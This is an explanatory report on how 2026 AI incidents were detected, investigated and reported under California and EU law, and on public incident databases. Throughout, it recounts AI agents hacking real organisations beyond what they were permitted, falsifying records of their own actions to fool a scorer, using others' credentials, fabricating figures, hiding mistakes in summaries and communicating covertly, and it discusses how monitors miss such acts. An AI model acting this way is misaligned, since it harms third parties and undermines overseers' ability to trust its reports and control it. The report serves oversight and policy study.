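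A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provided better evidence in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written and done. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. At least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. These findings make it much harder to argue that the agents hid nothing.

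The deception must also be aimed at the developer's controls or monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents explained why they wanted to falsify records, they wanted to fool the automated scorer that would mark their test, not a human. OpenAI could argue that this is cheating on a test, not deceiving its controls or monitoring. California could answer that the scorer belonged to OpenAI, and that OpenAI's staff would need the same records to find out what the agents had done. The falsifications the investigators found were also small experiments, so a court could reasonably rule for either side.

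A further condition excludes deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think this exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, but KQED writes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the statute better, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception.

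The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in that injured nobody to be far from a disaster on the scale the law describes. However, the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction and evaded their developer's control, and the law lists both among the ways a catastrophe could happen. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", but a warning about what AI agents might do one day does not prove that this model had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

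An incident must meet every condition, so the definition is narrower than any single condition suggests. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks three of the conditions are each 70% likely to be met, independently of one another. The chance that all three are met is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The lawyer could therefore think each condition was probably met and still advise the company that it probably did not have to report.

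California's officials reached the same conclusion. At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. He spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their findings, so he did not yet have the public evidence of falsified records. That evidence might not have changed his mind, because it does little to show that the condition about catastrophic risk was met.

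If the break-in had been reportable, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering it to report it to Cal OES. If those days ran from 20 July, when its staff made the connection to Hugging Face, the deadline would have been 4 August. OpenAI had told the public by then, but a public announcement is not the same as a report to Cal OES.

At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, because a company with nothing to report and a company that ignores the law both send the state nothing. Mission Local writes that the law did not cover the wiki either. In September, Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

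### Does the EU AI Act cover a model that nobody has released?

Under EU rules, the break-in most resembles a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories of the Code of Practice have to report. OpenAI is a full signatory. However, the Act may not have applied, because the main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Herbosch and his co-author Hannes Bastians hold that the break-in was reportable. Küsters disagrees in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August 2026 analysis for the Centre for European Policy. He notes that Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and he reads the reporting duty in Article 55(1)(c) as applying only to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally, so he sees no clear requirement to report such an incident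 to the AI Office.

His argument is strongest for the internal model, but Wijk and colleagues attribute about 5% of the agents to GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as publicly deployed. According to OpenAI, agents running on that model repeated part of the attack and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, an exemption for pre-release work does not fit it well. OpenAI could reply that the test version was not the released product, because it ran without the usual filters on hacking. It could also argue that the main break-in would have happened without GPT-5.6 Sol. That argument is reasonable under a but-for test, but it does not account for the data that the GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied.

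The Commission, however, told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model, including tests like OpenAI's, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. If internal use does count, both of Küsters' reasons fail, because they assume that the model was not on the market. But developers normally test a model by using it internally, so if every such test placed the model on the market, the exemption for testing would cover almost nothing.

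Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give companies enough legal certainty. He wants the Commission to explain its reading as soon as possible, and says the Act would need updating if the exemption turned out to be very broad.

The Code's commitment on serious incidents covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development, so OpenAI may have promised to report more than the Act requires. But the Code is meant to help companies show that they comply with the Act, so a company could argue that the commitment doesn't apply where the Act imposes no duty.

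### When a contained test leaks

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in the real world, as MLex explains. Letting an unreleased agent place orders with real shops counts as real-world testing, but giving it a copy of a shop on a sealed network does not. The distinction is harder to apply to OpenAI's test, because OpenAI planned a sealed test and the agents got out.

Suppose the engine maker from the earlier example tests a new engine in a van on a closed track. The van breaks through the fence and hits a parked car on a public road. The maker did not plan a road test and would say its work was exempt when it began, but what it had planned makes no difference to the car's owner.

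One way to decide such a case is to look at what the developer intended. A company would then know before it starts which rules apply. This approach also protects ordinary research, which lawmakers wanted to leave alone. But a developer with weak containment would have no more duty to report than one with strong containment, even though weak containment puts outsiders at risk.

The alternative is to look at where the effects occur. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. On this view, the exemption covers the test but not what the agent does on somebody else's computers, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

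This second reading fits the purpose of incident reporting better, but a company would not learn that the Act had applied until after an escape, and it is unclear how much of the Act would then apply. The company could easily comply with a duty to report the escape, but not with a duty to have assessed the model's systemic risks beforehand. A court could avoid this problem by treating only the escape as outside the exemption, but Küsters' other objection, that Article 55 covers only models on the market, would remain.

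The exemption has limits in ordinary research too. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that academics who publish their models and code on sites such as GitHub or Hugging Face may fall under the Act, even though they are only sharing their work. Those academics choose to release their work, and no court has yet decided how the Act applies when a model gets out of the laboratory without anyone choosing to release it.

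The dispute had little effect on how soon the authorities heard about this one incident. A signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so a deadline counted from 20 July would have fallen on 25 July, and OpenAI informed the Commission by 21 July. One could also count from 5 July, when OpenAI opened its first security incident, if the agents' activity on its own systems was already a serious breach. That deadline would have been 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. But OpenAI says it did not yet understand the wider implications, and at that point it had no outside victim to report.

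The dispute matters more for what OpenAI must report after the first notice. If the break-in was reportable, OpenAI must follow up with regular updates and a final report. If the notice was voluntary, OpenAI can decide how much more to disclose until the Commission makes a formal request. Küsters credits OpenAI and Hugging Face for disclosing technical details, but calls their willingness to do so a weak foundation for a security regime.

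### Why the wiki has no clear deadline

The Code's deadlines depend on the type of harm. As TNW points out, nobody has shown that the agents on DseWiki stole anything or did measurable harm, so none of the deadlines obviously applies. The Act's requirement to report "without undue delay" does not resolve this, because it too applies only to serious incidents.

The reporting requirement most likely to apply is the five-day period for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to Outlook Business, Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, described the agents' activity as a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed this, citing its own analysis. The four researchers say that some agents tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Even if they are right, a failed attempt may be only a near miss, and posting messages on a site that invites people to edit it is not obviously a security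 breach.

Serious harm to property, which must be reported within 15 days, seems less likely. The agents made thousands of unwanted changes to the wiki, and a moderator had to remove some of them. This was a nuisance, but the main test in the Commission's draft guidance is whether the owner can still use the property for its purpose, and that guidance covers only high-risk systems.

Whether OpenAI's report was late, and by how much, depends on the incident's category. Suppose, using an invented date, that OpenAI's officials understood on Monday 10 August what had happened and sent their report on Sunday 6 September. If the activity was a serious cybersecurity breach, the report was due on 15 August and was 22 days late. If it was serious harm to property, the report was due on 25 August and was 12 days late. If it was neither, OpenAI did not have to report it.

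The real dates are not public. Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesman who confirmed the report on 7 September, would not say when it had arrived, and neither he nor OpenAI has said which duty it was meant to fulfil. OpenAI may have concluded that the incident was serious, reported it as a precaution, or treated the report as voluntary. It is also unclear whether the agents were running on released models, so the exemption for research and testing could matter here too.

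The RubyGems case makes OpenAI's reasoning harder to guess. The company filed no formal report on it, although the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, according to Euractiv. An attempted attack sounds more serious than messages on a wiki, but OpenAI had accepted that its agents used the wiki and had not confirmed the attempted attack.

### What the outside investigators could examine

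OpenAI let a small group of outsiders investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The group included Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. METR and Redwood agreed on the terms with OpenAI on 29 July. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models for the analysis.

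The visit was meant to last two days, but OpenAI twice invited the investigators back because of gaps in the data, and they spent six days there in total. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added a broader set of 1,196, some of which were also in the first set. After each return visit, the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report.

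This work changed the public account of what had happened. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 of them had joined the attack. The explanation in July was that the agents were trying to get the answers to their test. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it.

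They could answer only seven agreed questions, about matters such as which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and whether they concealed their actions. OpenAI added the question of whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the first signs in May and the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network from 13 to 19 July.

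The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. One passage it removed concerned how the company had trained and used the main model.

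The investigators could not question the main model or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and most transcripts were missing a small amount of activity. The falsified records they found were easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more convincing ones.

There was too much material to read in six days, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making errors and adopting the agents' point of view. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

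According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a full investigation could take weeks or months and should examine, among other things, whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. Wijk and colleagues did not examine either question. They also could not establish whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

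Most importantly for the reporting rules, the investigators did not examine what OpenAI's managers knew and when, although both California's law and the Code count the reporting deadline from that knowledge. The best public evidence is OpenAI's own report. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Neither California nor the EU requires an independent investigation after an incident, so OpenAI could set the terms of this one. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes this gap in the EU's rules.

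### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in, even though Cal OES had said the company did not have to report it. The suit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by testing dangerous models without proper oversight and misleading the public about it (Lecher, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). It also alleges that the company is a public nuisance (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). As the press describes them, neither claim depends on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident.

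Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the alleged conduct. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports.

The state is still trying to find out what else happened. Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents", according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That number is an allegation and doesn't show how many of the incidents affected anyone outside OpenAI. His office subpoenaed the company in September. In November, the office said OpenAI had still not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the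 public* (2026). The lawsuit gives the state another way to seek OpenAI's internal records, including any that show who knew about the agents' activity in May.

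## How does a developer find, record and triage its own incidents?

A developer can find an incident by monitoring its models as they run, by searching old logs, or by hearing from staff or outsiders. It then has to record what happened, judge how serious it is, find the cause, tell the people affected and fix the fault. In 2026, developers often took far longer to find an incident than to tell the people affected. For example, Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and another nine days to tell the police.

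### How incidents come to light

Monitoring gives a developer its best chance of catching an incident while it is happening. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access.

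Monitors can miss incidents because someone has to decide in advance what they check for. They may also rely on records that an agent can change, as OpenAI's agents did in some of their Hugging Face transcripts. NIST, NSA and CISA list validating and securing monitors as a separate practice from monitoring.

A slower kind of monitoring is to review past conversations. OpenAI uses models it calls "AI judges" to pick out ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then to check whether ChatGPT had caused it. This can reveal problems that nobody had defined in advance, but only after they have happened, and only where users' settings let OpenAI use their data.

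Staff notice things that monitors miss, but their observations may never reach the people who handle an incident, as with the warning signs one OpenAI team saw in May. It helps to record every such observation in a single register that the incident team reads.

An employee whose company ignores a warning can go to the regulator. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool that lets people report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer officials' follow-up questions. EU whistleblower protection has expressly covered breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. However, the officials in Brussels who receive these reports can't switch off an agent, and many worrying events don't breach the Act.

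Victims don't always notice incidents themselves. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but the Philadelphia police department's filter treated the false tip as spam, and the police learned what it was only when Anthropic told them. The agencies advise developers to set up channels for reports from outsiders who do notice something. An outside tip in April 2026 led Anthropic to confirm a failure involving contractors at data-labelling companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

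Researchers and outside testers also find incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the real internet during one of the institute's tests. The German wiki where researchers found OpenAI's agents was unusually easy to search because it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On a busy forum, the same number of posts by agents might have looked like ordinary traffic.

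### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the search. The company reviewed transcripts of 141,006 hacking-test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In these tests, a model has to find a piece of secret information on an invented company's network.

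One person reading at five minutes per transcript would have needed about 11,750 hours, or nearly six working years. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day and had identified three incidents by the second, so software presumably did most of the searching.

The three incidents involved six runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the same real company, whose website had the invented target's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the fifth, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the last run, an unreleased research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

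Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the test environments. Neither company knew until the review. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand, watching the logs live or reading transcripts more thoroughly would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

It stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed anything.

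The search missed a separate batch of transcripts, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. A wider scan then found a fourth break-in, from January 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that in this break-in, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 viewed one person's personal information and changed the system's settings.

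In October, Anthropic also disclosed the false police tip and other misuse of public websites. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* traces these findings to the transcript reviews that began in July. The tip came from an automated process that tried out example tasks on random web pages, so a search of hacking tests would not have found it. The figure of three incidents in 141,006 runs therefore included only what Anthropic had found in one set of records by the end of July.

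Anthropic could find the January break-in only because it still had the transcripts at least six months later. The Code of Practice requires developers to keep incident documentation for five years, but this would not have covered the transcripts, which were ordinary logs until someone noticed the incident. Keeping customers' conversations for longer reduces their privacy, but this is much less of a concern for a developer's own tests, which rarely contain personal data.

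### What to write down

Suppose a developer hears that a purchasing agent built on its model has copied patient records from a hospital, as in the earlier example. On the first day, its staff will not know which details an authority, an engineer or a court will want later. The table gives a reasonable minimum for each step.

| Step | What the developer should record |
|---|---|
| Detection | Who or what noticed the event, when they noticed, and when the event began |
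| First record | The exact model version and whether it was public; the agent's instructions, tools and network access; who was operating it |
| Severity rating | The rating, who gave it and why, what they did not yet know, and which reporting laws they considered |
| Preserving evidence | Complete transcripts, each use of a tool and its result, network logs, and a note of anything missing or altered |
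| Finding the cause | The explanations that staff considered, and the result of any attempt to reproduce the event |
| Notification | Whom the developer told, when, and what it said |
| Correction | What the developer changed, when, and how it checked that the change worked |

The model version matters in an incident record because models from the same company behave differently. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newer research model stopped. A record that said only "Claude" would not have shown this difference.

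The exact instructions matter just as much, because without them nobody could tell whether a model had ignored a rule or the rules had a gap. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Anthropic had forbidden Claude Haiku 4.5, the model behind the false tip, to buy anything, open or sign in to an account, type in personal data or send anything destructive. It had not ruled out submitting forms.

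A detail as small as a time zone can make a search fail. The tip reached the police at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Philadelphia time. Many computer logs use Coordinated Universal Time, in which it was 3:27 a.m. on 19 July, so an engineer who searched those logs for 18 July would miss the tip.

Good practice can also destroy evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible. If a developer wipes those machines after each run, it has to copy the logs elsewhere first, ideally where the agents can't edit them.

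### How serious, and why did it happen?

Anthropic's incidents suggest that a single severity score, which the federal agencies recommend, may not be enough. Anthropic judged that the Opus 4.7 break-ins had the most serious impact, but SecurityWeek reports that it was most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5. The company was least worried by the January case, even though the model had seen someone's personal information, because the model had tried eight times to abandon the task before doing any harm.

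A developer could give each incident two ratings, one for the harm and one for what the behaviour suggests about the model. The harm rating helps decide whom to contact immediately. The behaviour rating is more useful to engineers, and it could put a harmless event near the top of their list.

Developers and victims may also disagree about severity. Anthropic wrote that the cases it disclosed in October "had minimal real-world impact". The Philadelphia police department agreed that its safeguards had limited the impact, but said this did not make it less serious that an AI system had posed as someone who knew about a homicide, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

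The first explanation of an incident is often incomplete. In July, Anthropic thought its three break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment in the models. A month later it also blamed two faults in the models, according to @IT's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese news report. One was a tendency to explain away evidence against an assumption, and the other was a willingness to take actions that could do real harm to finish a task.

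Each diagnosis leads to different repairs. For the operational failure, Anthropic moved its riskier tests to stronger isolation and added software that blocks unexpected internet use, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside evaluators to check their environments before a test, specify what a model may do and monitor its actions live. These measures don't change how a model reasons; that takes further training. If the record had identified only the misconfigured connection, the engineers might have addressed only that.

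After the October findings, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, Search Engine Journal reports. The measure is blunt, but a developer can take it before fully understanding the cause.

A developer sometimes has to correct its earlier reports. Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, rated the risk from its models as very low. Anthropic had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models, where some safety filters had been off. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised the February rating to low in a later report and said the discovery made similar unknown problems more likely.

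### OpenAI's framework of 16 September

OpenAI had no systematic process for publishing cases of misalignment until it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026. Before then, it often waited until it could put several cases in one report or add them to the documentation for a new model.

Under the framework, any employee may flag a case. Safety and alignment teams then work out what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to publish it, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. They put each case on one of three tracks:

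- cases ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days
- cases that need a minor investigation, which it aims to publish within 12 business days
- cases that need a larger investigation, which have no fixed timetable

The third track is for complex cases, particularly those involving outsiders. OpenAI says it would have put the Hugging Face break-in on this track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The public therefore has no target date for the kind of incident that caused the most concern, only for simpler ones. Complex investigations need more time, but OpenAI could still set a fixed date for a short first notice, as the EU's Code does.

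Each published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered it and what the company will do next. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* summarises the first six:

- An unreleased model wrote unrelated instructions into the summaries it used to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
- GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, altered summaries to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour.
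- A model used somebody's access key without permission while looking for earnings figures, failed to find them and made them up.
- A model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source, without telling the user.
- Models used a software repository as a message board.
- Agents working together shared files through a public website, although their task allowed only local files.

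Outsiders would have struggled to detect most of these cases, and none would clearly have been reportable under the laws described earlier. This is the best argument for a voluntary scheme. OpenAI also says it will publish cases before it has fully fixed them, so other developers can check their own models sooner.

OpenAI was slow to publish the first six cases by the new standard. It discovered several of them on 25 May, one on 9 July and one on 9 August, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. Six business days after 25 May would have been 2 June, but OpenAI published the May cases on 16 September, 114 days after discovering them. One of the file uploads took place in October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, so the public learned of it about 11 months later.

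The main objection is that OpenAI alone decides what qualifies. An employee can ask for publication, but the company's safety and alignment leaders make the decision, and no outsider reviews the cases they turn down. Some filtering is necessary because models often behave oddly, and most of that behavior is uninformative. OpenAI says it will work with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators on more objective criteria. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether six reports came from seven flagged cases or 700. OpenAI warns that the reports do not show how often misalignment occurs.

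### What other developers have published

Anthropic has published its incidents as its reviews found them, with three break-ins in July, a fourth in September and four types of unintended behaviour in October. Its July post gives more detail than OpenAI's framework requires, including the number of runs Anthropic searched and the dates it found the incidents and contacted the victims. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four break-ins.

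The October report says less about who was affected and does not name the outside organisations. Anthropic said some of them had asked not to be named, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Engadget adds that the aim was to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason to leave names out of a public report, but without them outsiders have to trust Anthropic's description of the impact.

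Anthropic reports misuse separately. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which people used Claude to do harm. This separation resembles the federal guidance's distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions.

Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026. According to The Indian Express, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI were among the companies that reported incidents months after they happened.

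### Short deadlines and long delays

The 2026 incidents had two delays, one before the developer noticed and one before it told the people affected. According to the White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, Anthropic discovered its misuse of government websites in late September. By 9 October, it said it had notified each agency. The incidents included the 20 visa applications described earlier.

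An OpenAI agent also broke into an Australian government website and accessed private data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026). OpenAI apologised in September, according to CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website*. TechRadar counted 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia, apparently about this break-in.

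| Incident in 2026 | Event | Detection | Affected party told | Event to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 81 days |
| 20 incomplete visa applications (Anthropic) | May to August | Late September | By 9 October | Roughly one to five months |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | – | – | – | 84 days |
| Three break-ins during tests (Anthropic) | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | Up to nearly four months |
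| Fourth break-in (Anthropic) | January | After the July review | By September | At least six months |

It is hard to tell what went wrong from the total delay alone. OpenAI needs better monitoring if it found the Medicare break-in on day 80, but if it found the break-in on day 5, it needs to explain why it said nothing for 79 days.

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Most of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the tip, and a reporting deadline hardly affects that part. If a 72-hour rule like New York's had covered the tip, Anthropic would have had to report it by 1 October, three days after discovering it on 28 September, and its notice would have been six days late. Meeting that deadline would have shortened the police's wait from 81 days to 75.

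The state laws set no time limit for detecting an incident, so a developer can meet a very short reporting deadline and still report an event months after it happened. The EU's "without undue delay" requirement also applies to tracking. A regulator could use it most easily against a provider that had logs to search and had been warned, as every developer was when Hugging Face and OpenAI made their public disclosures in July.

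### Harm in other companies' products

Many incidents happen in products that the model's developer did not build, such as the purchasing agent in the hospital example. The developer sees at most the requests that reach its servers. If the software company that built the agent had downloaded the model and run it on its own machines, the developer would have seen nothing.

A developer can monitor requests when it can see them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes checks on agents that customers build with its models. The checks assess whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when it takes a consequential action, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. They can also stop the conversation.

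OpenAI warns that a flag is a reason to review an agent's actions, not proof that the agent disobeyed. An agent that deletes 10,000 files may be out of control, or its user may have asked it to clear an old disk. Often only the customer can tell which, so the developer needs a contact at each customer who will answer quickly, and the customer needs to keep its own logs.

Victims also have trouble tracing an agent back to its developer. A victim usually sees a network address, a time and whatever the visitor typed. The address may belong to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers, and many different agents may run on the same model. Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was. The false tip to the Philadelphia police had no name or contact details.

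Even when something claiming to be an agent names its developer, it might be wrong, or it might be a person. According to The Insider's Russian news report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, the AI research lab Transluce recorded a failed attempt to attack the US Department of Education's website but could only presume that the agents were connected to OpenAI.

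A developer can more easily match a complaint to one of its agents if it has logged the agents' network traffic. NIST, NSA and CISA advise sending any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway, a single point that all their traffic has to pass. If the gateway logs the time, destination and originating run of each request, a developer that receives a complaint from a hospital can search for the hospital's network address and find the agent. Without that log, it would have to search the transcripts for an agent that mentioned the hospital, and rely on the agent having recorded its actions truthfully.

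## What do public AI incident databases contain?

Public databases of AI incidents mostly contain events that journalists, courts or victims have already made public. McGregor writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that companies share few of their own records, partly because they fear that plaintiffs will use written accounts of harm in lawsuits. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, one of the five main databases.

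| Collection | Run by | What it covers | How entries get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | Specific events in which AI helped cause alleged harm or near harm | Anyone can submit a public source; human editors review it |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to them | Software finds them in the news |
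| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Incidents from the AI Incident Database, with added risk labels | A language model assigns the labels |
| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC, an independent project | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation | Anyone can submit a case; AIAAIC reviews it |
| AI Incident Sharing | MITRE, a US nonprofit | Attacks and accidents involving AI systems in use | Anyone can submit a case; approved organisations receive anonymised data |

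### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk to NIST, McGregor (2026) recalled rejecting the word "accidents" because it leaves out deliberate harm, and "hazards" because a hazard isn't an event.

In the AI Incident Database, a *report* is a source, such as a news article or court filing, and an *incident* is the editors' short account of the event it describes. The database held 6,173 reports by 14 May 2026, roughly four for each incident. The newest incident on its website in mid-November was number 1828, but the total may be slightly lower because editors retire some numbers when they merge duplicates.

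*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out five tests that an event must pass to qualify. It must be a specific event, involve an identifiable AI system, and have caused harm or nearly done so. The AI must have contributed to the harm, and at least one source must support the essential facts. To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. For example, if a company's AI project leaks staff data because of an ordinary password failure, the leak doesn't qualify.

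The rule on near harm usually excludes events in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed. If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts its power, the event counts, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually doesn't. A developer would want to know about both events, and the second could be a near miss under the federal guidance if the robot was acting on its own initiative.

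Editors do not decide whether the allegations are true. They add words such as "reportedly" to an incident's title when the facts are disputed, and remove them once a court or regulator makes a formal finding.

The OECD's monitor casts a much wider net. Its formal definitions come from the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An *AI incident* is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

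- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The list of harms resembles the one in the EU AI Act, but it doesn't require the harm to be serious or the disruption of infrastructure to be irreversible.

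The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the monitor gets its news from Event Registry, which processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Event Registry data* acknowledges that Event Registry defines AI broadly enough to include many systems that scientists would not call AI. The monitor's entries include AI-generated explanations of why each event qualifies. For example, one entry covers advertisements that imitated an actress's voice and face to sell false medical cures. According to its explanation, this was an incident because the advertisements deceived people and might have endangered their health.

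In mid-September 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 17,000 to 17,600 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Much of this gap comes from the monitor's broader criteria for inclusion. Its September entries included a warning by China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats and a story about agents that developed opaque ways of communicating in simulated environments. Neither would normally count as an incident under Atherton and McGregor's rules, because the first describes a general risk and the second happened in a test.

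The OECD followed its definitions in 2025 with a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, most of them optional. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents*, the framework is meant to make reporting consistent enough for authorities and companies to learn from incidents in other countries.

AIAAIC, which began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk, accepts cases that the other collections might reject. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC particularly asks for cases of demonstrable harm and cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. For example, if a council used a secret formula to rank benefit claimants and people protested, the case could qualify before anyone had shown that the formula harmed any claimants.

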